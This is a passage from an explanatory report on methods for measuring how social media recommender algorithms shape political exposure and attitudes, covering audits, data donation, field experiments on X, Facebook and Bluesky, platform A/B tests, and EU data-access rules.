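This design is more realistic than most audits because it uses real histories, but its bots follow recommendations blindly, while people choose among them. Suppose three of 30 sidebar videos are far-right. A bot that picks at random will play one of them a tenth of the time, but someone who is looking for them can play one every time. The calculation would attribute that person's viewing to preference, although the recommender supplied the videos. Years of earlier recommendations may also have helped shape the person's tastes, as in the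 fitness-video example. Hosseinmardi and colleagues have good evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations push passive viewers to the far right, but much less evidence about how people acquired their tastes.

The finding also does not settle the older argument about YouTube. The company changed its recommender in 2019 and said the change had cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 per cent. The researchers ran their bots in early 2023 and could not recreate the earlier system. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and left out mobile phones.

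### Two feeds for the same person

In data donation, real users give researchers records of what they were shown or did. For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,115 Americans who shared lists of the pages and groups they followed. The researchers collected 193 million posts from a sample of these sources. After weighting the participants to resemble the population, they estimated that about 18 per cent of what people could have seen was political. The share was 12 per cent for those aged 18 to 24 and 25 per cent for those over 65. But the donated lists don't show which posts Facebook chose, and in 2021 and 2022 posts from followed sources made up only 30 to 40 per cent of what people saw in their feeds.

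Outsiders can record the feed itself with a browser extension. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used one to collect the first ten posts in the algorithmic Twitter feeds of each of 806 American users in February 2023. At the same moment, they downloaded the ten latest posts from the accounts each person followed. The extension covered the screen while it collected the posts, so participants first saw them when the researchers showed them both sets in random order and asked about each post.

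The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much posts in the chronological feed vary.

| Participants' answers | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship of the post | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
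| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wish to see such posts, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such posts, politics only | −0.18 SD |

Because each person served as their own control, the differences can't come from angrier people choosing the algorithmic feed. Users' choices of whom to follow don't fully explain the differences either, although the algorithm may have influenced those choices earlier by introducing users to new accounts.

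Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's feed. The reduction came almost entirely from removing posts by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. They had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, so a platform with a larger supply might do better.

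The questions about readers' feelings go slightly beyond exposure, but they measure a reaction to one post during a survey, not whether anyone was still angry the next day. The volunteers, who had all agreed to install the extension, were also younger than American Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

In December 2025, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues reused these feeds in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* to find out which accounts had gained viewers. To balance the sample, they matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these participants and the algorithmic feeds of 179. Right-leaning accounts generally gained viewers in the algorithmic feed, while news organisations such as the Associated Press lost them.

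Once the researchers adjusted for each account's posting style, its verification status, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it, leaning right no longer predicted a gain, but leaning left still predicted a loss. Right-leaning accounts posted more content that stirred up conflict, and Musk had interacted with 17 per cent of them, compared with 4 per cent of left-leaning ones. These differences help explain why right-leaning accounts gained, but users of every party still saw more of them. Efstratiou and colleagues acknowledge that the associations may not be causal. For example, Musk may have replied to accounts that were already doing well.

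An appendix to their study shows how misleading a percentage can be. In algorithmic feeds, right-leaning accounts rose from about 7 to 14 per cent of the accounts shown to Democrats and from about 50 to 57 per cent of those shown to Republicans, an increase of six or seven percentage points in both cases. Relative to the accounts that participants followed, however, the increase was 105 per cent for Democrats and only 13 per cent for Republicans. These figures make it sound as if Twitter promoted right-leaning accounts much more heavily to Democrats, but they differ mainly because Democrats started with such a small share.

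All of these feeds date from February 2023, a month before Twitter first published its code, and the company has since replaced the system. The results are good evidence about Twitter at that time, but at most a reason to repeat the test on X today.

### Before and after a ranking change

Updates to a recommender system disrupt most audits, but some researchers study the updates themselves. If a platform changes its ranking on a known date, they can compare exposure before and after. They also need a comparison group that the change did not target, because exposure may shift for other reasons.

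Facebook announced in February 2021 that it would test showing less news and political content. It extended the reduction to all users in 2022 and announced in January 2025 that it would end it. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations and almost 400,000 by 21 other pages, such as shops, restaurants and sports leagues. They could not see how many people had viewed the posts, so they counted reactions such as likes.

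Average reactions to news fell by 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose by 78 per cent. A difference-in-differences comparison divides one change by the other:

(1 − 0.78) ÷ (1 + 0.78) = 0.12

Relative to the other pages, news pages lost 88 per cent of their reactions. This figure is right only if news and restaurant chains would have followed the same trend without the policy. Talaga and colleagues support that assumption by showing the two had moved roughly in parallel before 2021. They also found that news organisations kept posting at a steady rate and that visits to a sample of their websites held up.

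The timing fits less well. A statistical search for sudden shifts dated one large drop to April 2022, six weeks before the announcement the researchers link to it. It dated the recovery to early December 2024, a month after a presidential election and a month before Meta announced the end of the policy. Meta may have introduced the changes before announcing them, and the estimated dates are uncertain by several weeks. Still, the election could account for part of the recovery.

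Zaman and colleagues also studied the 2021 change, but they counted what pages published, whereas Talaga and colleagues counted how people responded. They used earlier trends to forecast what would have happened without the change, and found that the political share of posts did not change significantly and the number of political posts fell by about half a per cent. They conclude that the policy probably made little difference to how much politics people felt they were seeing. The two studies' findings look opposed but are compatible if publishers posted as much as before and Facebook showed their posts to fewer people.

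Zaman and colleagues found that after Facebook began to favour posts that started conversations in 2018, the political share of posts from followed sources rose 15.5 per cent above the forecast in the first year and 22.1 per cent over four years. They suggest that Facebook had filtered out non-political posts. Their data are more direct evidence that pages published fewer such posts, perhaps because those posts no longer reached many people. The four years also included the pandemic, a presidential election and the start of the 2021 policy, any of which could have changed what pages posted.

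The number of reactions tracks exposure more closely than the number of posts does, but reactions can also fall because readers scroll past news without responding. Talaga and colleagues checked reactions against some data on views and found them a reasonable substitute for views. Measuring exposure directly would require Meta's records of how often it showed each post.

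## How can the effect on users be measured by experiment?

A field experiment estimates a feed's influence by randomly assigning real users to different feeds and comparing the groups afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, both in traits such as age, mood and politics and in traits that nobody thought to measure. If people then use the feed they were assigned and stay in the study, a later difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the feeds.

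Researchers can ask people to change a setting the platform already offers, persuade the platform to run the experiment, or re-rank the feed themselves. All three methods require many participants.

### How many users a small effect requires

Political attitudes vary far more between people than a few weeks of a different feed is likely to change them. Researchers therefore express effects in standard deviations (SD) of the attitude. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages (the typical error due to chance) is √(2/n) SD.

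Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent. The true effect, d, then has to be 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 for the false-alarm limit and 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance. Solving for n gives:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| True effect | Users per group | Total users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 790 |
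| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 12,560 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 34,900 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many users. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations is tiny for any one person, since it would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to the 51st. Several of the experiments below had to test for effects of about this size.

Researchers need fewer participants if they ask everyone the same question before the experiment as well as after it. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier ones account for 64 per cent of the variation in the later ones (0.8²), leaving 36 per cent as noise. The total needed to detect an effect of 0.03 SD then falls from 34,900 to about 12,600. To allow for a fifth of participants dropping out, researchers have to recruit about 15,700.

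### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X lets users switch between its algorithmic and chronological feeds, so researchers could run an experiment in 2023 without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and offered $2.50 for sticking to it and answering a second survey, on average seven weeks later. In all, 4,965 people completed the second survey.

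About three-quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the study contained two experiments. Of the 1,206 chronological users, 580 switched to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed. Of the 3,759 algorithmic users, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed.

The table gives the percentage of each group with a given answer. Gauthier and colleagues calculated the effects before rounding.

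| Answer after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Effect of switching on, in points (95% interval) | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Chooses priorities typical of Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | 23.4 | 22.4 |
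| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4 | 40.9 | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | 41.0 | 40.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions in a conservative direction, while switching it off changed almost nothing. Those who switched it on ended up giving much the same answers as people who had been using it all along.

Testing many questions raises the risk of a chance finding, so the researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching on raised this index by 0.12 SD (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). The estimated effect of switching off was 0.02 SD (P = 0.45), which implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. An equal and opposite effect of −0.12 SD would lie well outside that range, so the asymmetry isn't just a failure to detect a change.

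People's views on particular issues moved, but neither switch had a detectable effect on the combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one). The estimates were −0.004 SD for switching on and 0.002 SD for switching off. Given their P-values, an effect larger than about 0.04 SD in either direction is unlikely.

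Some participants did not use the feed they were assigned. About 85 per cent said they had used it always or most of the time, and among those whose setting the researchers could observe, 89 per cent were using it. The main estimates compare people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, because excluding those who did not comply could leave two groups that no longer match. This comparison understates the effect of using the feed. If 85 per cent of each group complied and the rest used the other feed, assignment changed the feed of only 70 per cent of people, and the effect on them would be 0.12 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.17 SD. Gauthier and colleagues describe their own estimates as very similar with and without a correction for non-compliance.

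### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think that the algorithm has a lasting effect on which accounts a person follows. To check this, they used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in the algorithmic and chronological feeds of several hundred participants. Conservative posts were 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3 per cent more common. Posts by political activists were 27 per cent more common, while posts by news organisations were 58 per cent less common.

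The researchers also checked which accounts 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists (an increase of 0.18 SD, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.32). As a result, even their chronological feeds contained about 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts. People who had switched it off kept following the same kinds of accounts, so they still saw many of the same authors.

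This would explain the asymmetry, but nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again. The claim that its effect persists is based on a comparison between people who had originally chosen different feeds. The chronological users were older, better educated and more often white. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but chronological users may also, for example, want more control and react differently to the same posts. A third stage, in which half of those who had switched the algorithm on switched it off again, would test the explanation directly.

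### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

A platform can change the feed inside its own app, on phones as well as computers, and record what people see. Meta did this with a group of academics in 2020. They gave a random group of users a chronological feed for three months around the presidential election, while a control group kept the default algorithm (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

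People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect on affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 SD.

In a companion experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning from 54 to 36 per cent of what users saw. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no measurable effect among 23,377 users on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, and rules out effects of 0.12 SD or more. The experiment could still have missed effects slightly smaller than the shift in opinion that Gauthier and colleagues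 found on X, which was 0.12 SD.

The project's newest experiment, which a team led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin published in July 2026, removed posts by sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that the experiment removed these posts for three months for half of its nearly 16,000 participants. None of the ten outcomes changed on either platform, but the removed posts were only about three of the 250 that a Facebook user viewed each day.

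The average effect can also be close to zero when a minority is strongly affected. Untrustworthy sources supplied most of the political and social content that the most exposed 2.5 per cent of Facebook users saw from pages and groups. If removing the untrustworthy content changed these users' beliefs by 0.5 standard deviations (SD), a large effect, and didn't change anyone else's, the average effect would be 0.0125 SD, which would take about 200,000 participants to detect. The researchers examined the heaviest consumers separately and found no change, but this estimate was less precise.

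### The dispute over the control group

Around the election, Meta also made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to limit false claims about voter fraud, so the control group's algorithm changed partway through the experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argued that this undermined Guess and colleagues' finding that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, they found that the untrustworthy share of views fell by about 24 per cent from the day of the election until early March.

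The two figures can be combined in a rough calculation. If the amount of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the amount in the algorithmic feed was 59. If the emergency changes reduced that amount by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, it would have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, under the ordinary algorithm. The gap would shrink from 41 to 22 per cent but not reverse. The true correction could be smaller, because the measures covered only part of the experiment, or larger, because false claims about the election may have surged at the same time and hidden some of the reduction. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

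Courthouse News reported that *Science* published a response from Guess and colleagues alongside the criticism. Their original article had already acknowledged that the results might have been different with another alternative to Facebook's usual ranking. But that caveat concerns the treatment group's feed, and the complaint was that the control group's feed had changed without readers being told. Critics of the collaboration make the same point in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, an answer to two of the project's academics, noting that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

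The criticism is stronger for the findings on exposure than for those on attitudes. Without the emergency changes, the two feeds would probably have differed less in untrustworthy content, so there is no particular reason to expect a larger effect on beliefs. The measures may have changed other things that matter more, but the public doesn't know when most of the measures were in place or exactly what they did. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the academics registered their analysis in advance, while Meta had no duty to register changes to its ranking. A company that knew it was being studied could improve its algorithm during the study.

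Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say on the text. But the project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission", as UTS notes.

### Re-ranking the feed in the browser

Researchers can run experiments without the platform's permission by changing the feed after it leaves the platform. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024 and published their results in *Science* in 2025. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes a browser extension that intercepts the For You feed and sends it to a server. There, a language model checks each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for partisan violence. A post with at least four of them counts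 as hostile. The server reorders the feed and returns it to the screen, which delays the feed by about three seconds for everyone, including the control groups.

Participants used their normal feed for three days. The team then changed it for seven days in two parallel experiments, one with fewer hostile posts and one with more. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) in short surveys inside the feed and again the day after the experiment ended.

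| Compared with control group | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts moved per person per day, average | 85 down | 11 up |
| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
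| Sadness, in the feed | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

The confidence intervals for the final survey nearly reach zero, so it matters that the results in opposite directions support each other. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by that survey. Piccardi and colleagues compare a change of about two degrees to three years of rising hostility between American parties. The comparison conveys the size of the change, but a national trend lasts, and nobody measured whether the changes in the experiment lasted beyond the following day.

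The experiment shows that a feed with less hostility makes people slightly warmer towards their opponents, but it does not measure the influence of X's own algorithm. To conclude that X makes people colder, we would also need to know how much hostility its ranking adds compared with some other feed.

A larger test followed within months. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) modified Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time for 9,386 people, from September 2024 to February 2025. It compared the normal feeds with five alternatives, three of them chosen through a competition. One added news from reliable outlets, and another promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones.

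Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, or about 1.5 degrees in the gap between participants' ratings of the two parties. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The two alternatives just mentioned had the largest effects, at 0.044 and 0.042 SD. The team found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD.

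The polarisation result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but it was one of ten main outcomes. If the outcomes were independent and the extension affected none of them, the chance of at least one false positive would still be about 40 per cent. The similar finding by Piccardi and colleagues makes a fluke less likely. The extension worked only on computers, so people still saw their ordinary feeds on their phones, and the full effect could be larger.

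### Building feeds on an open platform

Bluesky is a social network that uses an open technical standard, the AT Protocol. Anyone can build a feed and offer it to other users, and it works in the app like one of Bluesky's own. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) argues that this lets outsiders control a working part of a live platform without a company's permission and without altering the page on someone's screen, which they could not do before.

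William Brady and colleagues ran an experiment that *Nature* published in May 2026. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less space to toxic posts and to people who post constantly.

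Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The users' own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. After the election, people with the less toxic feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed.

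Because the researchers wrote all three algorithms, they knew what they were comparing and that nobody had changed it during the experiment. This also means that their engagement feed only imitates those of large platforms. Nature's *Peer Review File* (2026) records other doubts that referees had raised about the plan. One thought that paid recruits with new, anonymous accounts and no friends on the network would tell researchers little about ordinary social media. Another warned that the smallest effect on attitudes the design could detect was 0.10 SD, while earlier work had found effects of 0.03 to 0.06 SD. By the formula above, detecting effects of that size would require about three to eleven times as many people.

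In future, researchers may not need to pay people to try an unfamiliar network. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes a Bluesky feed of scientific papers that attracted more than 1,000 daily users without paying them. An experiment on such a feed would study people who had chosen to use it, although readers of scientific papers are not typical of the public.

### Why the X and Meta results can both be true

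The table shows that the two experiments' findings overlap very little, though newspaper readers could easily conclude that one proved feed algorithms change political opinions and the other proved they don't.

| | X, algorithm switched on | X, algorithm switched off | Facebook, algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2023 | 2020 |
| Participants | 1,206 | 3,759 | about 23,000 |
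| Length | 7 weeks | 7 weeks | 3 months |
| Affective polarisation | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Other political attitudes | More conservative | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who already had it. Gauthier and colleagues did the same in half of their experiment on X and got the same result. Only Gauthier and colleagues also gave the algorithm to people who had not been using it.

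Nobody knows whether switching Facebook's algorithm on would have changed opinions in 2020, but there are two reasons to expect a smaller effect than on X. First, Nyhan and colleagues report that politics made up about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw that year, whereas close to half of the posts that participants in the X study saw were political. The teams counted political posts differently, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. Second, X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. An algorithm that amplified both sides equally might polarise people or leave their opinions unchanged, without moving the average to the right.

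The re-ranking experiments are also compatible with the Meta results. A chronological feed removes the ranking algorithm but leaves many hostile posts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted those posts directly. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, slightly smaller than the smallest effect Guess and colleagues could reliably detect with 23,000 participants, so the null result does not rule out an effect of that size.

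### When users affect one another

Comparing two groups measures the effect of a ranking only if one person's feed doesn't influence another person's answers. Statisticians call a violation of this condition interference. It is almost unavoidable on a social network, because users' replies appear in other users' feeds.

Suppose a new ranking makes a person 1 point less hostile by changing which posts they see, and that calmer people write calmer posts, which would make everyone another 2 points less hostile if all users had the new ranking. If the platform gives it to a random half of users, the calmer posts have half that effect. The treated half become 2 points less hostile (1 from the new ranking and 1 from the calmer posts), and the control half become 1 point less hostile. The measured difference is 1 point, but switching the whole platform would make users 3 points less hostile.

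Interference can also exaggerate an effect. If a platform boosts the posts of a random half of authors, those authors gain viewers partly by drawing them away from the other half. The experiment would show a large benefit, most of which would disappear if every author got the boost.

One remedy is to assign everyone in a community, such as a town or a cluster of friends, to the same feed. This captures influence within each community but requires more people, because members of a community tend to think alike and so each adds less information. The required number rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a community and ρ is the correlation between its members' attitudes. With communities of 100 and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 3, and detecting an effect of 0.03 SD takes 104,000 people instead of 34,900. Even then, a national politician who starts writing differently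 to suit the new ranking will reach both the treatment and control groups.

Stray and colleagues expect that applying their rankings to a whole platform would reduce polarisation further, because journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively. That is plausible, but writers might equally learn to imitate the signs of a constructive post while staying as divisive as before. The experiment reached too few users to test either possibility.

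### Dropout, self-reports and time

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but people can leave for reasons connected to their feed. If a new ranking annoys the most partisan users so much that they quit, the remaining group will look less polarised even though nobody's views have changed. In the X experiment, 22.7 per cent of people told to switch feeds dropped out, against 20.9 per cent of those told to stay. Gauthier and colleagues recalculated their results under extreme assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropout did not explain them. Stray and colleagues lost more participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed their extension, they analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered a survey, and they received only 3,739 responses to the final survey. They found no sign that different kinds of people had left different groups, though they could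 check only the traits they had recorded.

Most of these outcomes are also answers to survey questions, so participants who guess a study's purpose may give the expected answer. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, and the others who guessed named changes the researchers hadn't made. Participants in the X experiment, however, knew which feed they were using. That is unlikely to have changed their view of Ukraine's president, but it could have affected how much they said they used X. Platforms' logs are better evidence of use, but they don't record what users believe.

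None of these experiments lasted more than six months, while many people have used the same platforms for over a decade. Stray and colleagues argue that their experiment was long enough for users to settle into a new pattern, because companies find that people take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. But that finding mostly concerns how people use a product, and political opinions may change more slowly.

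Switching users to a chronological feed also changes several things at once. Posts from strangers disappear, the remaining posts appear in a new order, and people spend less time on the platform. Guess and colleagues' null result could therefore reflect opposing effects that cancel out, such as a benefit from less time online and a harm from more untrustworthy posts. To separate the effect of order from that of content, researchers could add a third group who see only posts from accounts they follow, ranked by predicted engagement. Comparing this group with chronological users would isolate the effect of order, including any effect through time spent, and comparing it with For You users would isolate the effect of adding strangers' posts.

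## What can platforms' own data and experiments add?

Platforms can assign millions of accounts to different rankings without asking anyone to install anything, so they avoid the difficulty outside researchers have in recruiting enough users and keeping them in a study. They run such experiments all the time to decide which changes to launch. Much of the evidence outsiders want may therefore already be in company records.

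### How a platform tests a ranking change

An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions of a product. Suppose engineers want to know the effect of cutting the weight on replies from 20 to 5. A program turns each account number into an effectively random number, then uses it to assign 500,000 accounts to the new weight and 500,000 to a control group with the old one. The same account number always gives the same result, so each account stays in one group throughout the test. After a fortnight, the engineers compare the groups' averages for time spent, replies, reports and other measures.

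With 500,000 users in each group, an experiment can detect even tiny differences. If time spent has a standard deviation of 40 minutes a day, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 40 × √(2/500,000), or 0.08 minutes. A drop of 18 seconds (0.3 minutes) a day would be nearly four standard errors, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

A test like this directly measures influence on what people do, but it shows what they believe or feel only if the company also surveys them. Two weeks is also too short to reveal slow changes, and some users may react to the novelty of a new ranking, then return to their old habits.

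A holdback group can help a company measure a feature's long-term effects. This is a small random group of users who go without the feature for months or years after everyone else gets it. If the company keeps improving the feature, the holdback also measures the combined effect of the improvements. Suppose 20 successive changes each raised time spent by 0.5 per cent in their own tests. If the gains all lasted and multiplied, the total would be about 10.5 per cent. If users with all 20 changes spent only 4 per cent more time than the holdback group, most of the gains must have faded or overlapped.

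### Twitter's study of political amplification

Twitter began such an experiment in June 2016, when it introduced machine-learned ranking to the home feed. It kept a random 1 per cent of accounts on the chronological feed and chose another 4 per cent with the ranked feed for comparison. As new people joined, it assigned their accounts to the two groups in the same way. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) used these groups in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* to test whether the ranking favoured some politicians over others. The team included Twitter employees and a paid consultant.

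The experiment included about 9.3 million daily users, nearly 2 million of them in the control group. With groups of that size, Twitter could detect a difference of about 0.002 SD in anything it recorded for everyone, by the usual standard for reliable detection (2.8 standard errors). Even if only one user in a hundred had answered a questionnaire about politics, Twitter could have detected an effect of 0.023 SD, as long as the same kinds of people answered in both groups. That is slightly smaller than the 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues found by re-ranking three platforms. The control group had also gone without the ranking for up to four years, far longer than in any of the outside experiments.

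The published study, however, measured exposure, not opinions. It counted reach, the number of people who had at least one of a given set of tweets on their screen, with half the tweet visible for half a second. Amplification was the percentage by which reach in the ranked group exceeded reach in the chronological group, adjusted for the groups' sizes, so 100 per cent means that the ranking doubled the audience.

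Huszár and colleagues applied this to 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. The ranking amplified every major party, some by more than 200 per cent. It amplified the main party of the right significantly more than the main party of the left in every country except Germany, where the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167 per cent and the Liberals 43 per cent. In the United Kingdom, the Conservatives gained 176 per cent and Labour 112 per cent.

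When the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true, because a party's reach depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and the ranking doubles every politician's reach from 100 people to 200. In chronological feeds, the same 100 people see both members of a party. If the ranking shows both members of the first party to the same 200 people, that party's combined reach doubles, an amplification of 100 per cent. If it shows the members of the second party to two separate groups of 200 people, that party's combined reach quadruples, an amplification of 300 per cent, although all four politicians gained equally.

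The results for news were less clear and depended on who had rated the outlets' political bias. With one set of ratings, the ranking amplified partisan sources more than centrist ones, and the right slightly more than the left. With another, the main difference was that the most left-wing outlets were amplified less than the rest.

The experiment also had limits that its size could not fix. People in the control group saw posts that friends with ranked feeds had passed on, and the researchers expected this interference to make their figures too low. Control users also still received personalised notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow. Some people in the ranked group had switched to the latest tweets on their phones. Twitter had also used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment kept changing in response to the experiment.

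The figures describe Twitter's 2020 ranking system, which no longer exists. That system generally amplified far-right and far-left parties, including Germany's AfD, less than moderate ones. Early in 2025, X showed Prama and colleagues' two test accounts far more of the AfD than of any mainstream party. The studies used different baselines, but the contrast is a good reason not to cite the earlier result as evidence about X today. X could repeat the earlier study with a holdback group, while outsiders could only approximate it.

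### A proposal to borrow the companies' methods

If companies already have the best methods for studying their recommenders, outsiders could ask to use them. Experts at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, suggested this as a way to find out whether recommenders lead users towards harmful content. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) describes their progress. They proposed a fact-finding study that would use a company's internal methods, and chose to focus on terrorist and violent extremist content because companies were already discussing it with governments.

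They argued that the study would not endanger users' rights or the company's intellectual property. An A/B test is well suited to protecting both, because the outsiders would need to see only how much more extremist content one group went on to watch than the other. The users' records and the ranking code could stay inside the company.

The plan's weakness was that it needed a company's agreement. Knott and colleagues presented it at a GPAI summit and spent the next year discussing a pilot. CEIMIA, the Montreal centre that supports the work, then announced on its *Governance and Human Rights* page a plan to help EU bodies implement the DSA's audit and transparency duties. The same project leads later produced GPAI's *How the DSA can enable a public science* (2025), which looks to legislation for the access they had first sought by agreement.

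### Internal research disclosed in court

Some internal research has become public through a court case. School districts in the United States are suing Meta and other companies over harm to young people, and Meta had to hand over documents about a study called Project Mercury. According to Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*, the company began the project in 2019 to examine polarisation, news habits, well-being and daily social life. Its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happens when people deactivate Facebook.

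According to Meta's internal documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports school districts' allegations that Meta then called off further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings, while an employee insisted privately that the findings were valid. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*.

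Expectations are hard to keep from biasing any study of this kind, because participants know that they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may say that they do. The public has also seen the study mainly through filings by people suing Meta, who have no reason to quote findings that weaken their case.

Even if the finding is sound, it concerns the effect of using Facebook, not the effect of its ranking. Suppose anxiety averages 50 points among people who use Facebook as usual and 46 among those who leave for a week. Leaving removes the ranking, but also friends' posts, arguments, advertisements, notifications and the time spent on them. People who stayed on Facebook with a chronological feed might have scored 46, in which case the ranking would account for the whole difference. They might also have scored 50, if the ranking had no effect, or 52, if it reduced anxiety.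 A deactivation study can't distinguish these cases because it has no group that used the platform under a different ranking.

### How researchers can demand data under EU law

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal claim to data from very large platforms and search engines. Under paragraph 12, researchers at non-profit organisations as well as universities can ask a platform directly for data that is public on its site, such as posts. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, but a national regulator must vet the researchers first.

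Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, lists seven conditions for researchers' access to platform data in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data they request, that the research concerns systemic risks in the EU or measures against them, and that they will publish the results free of charge. Systemic risks include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, minors or mental health. The Weizenbaum Institute notes that applicants don't have to live in the EU.

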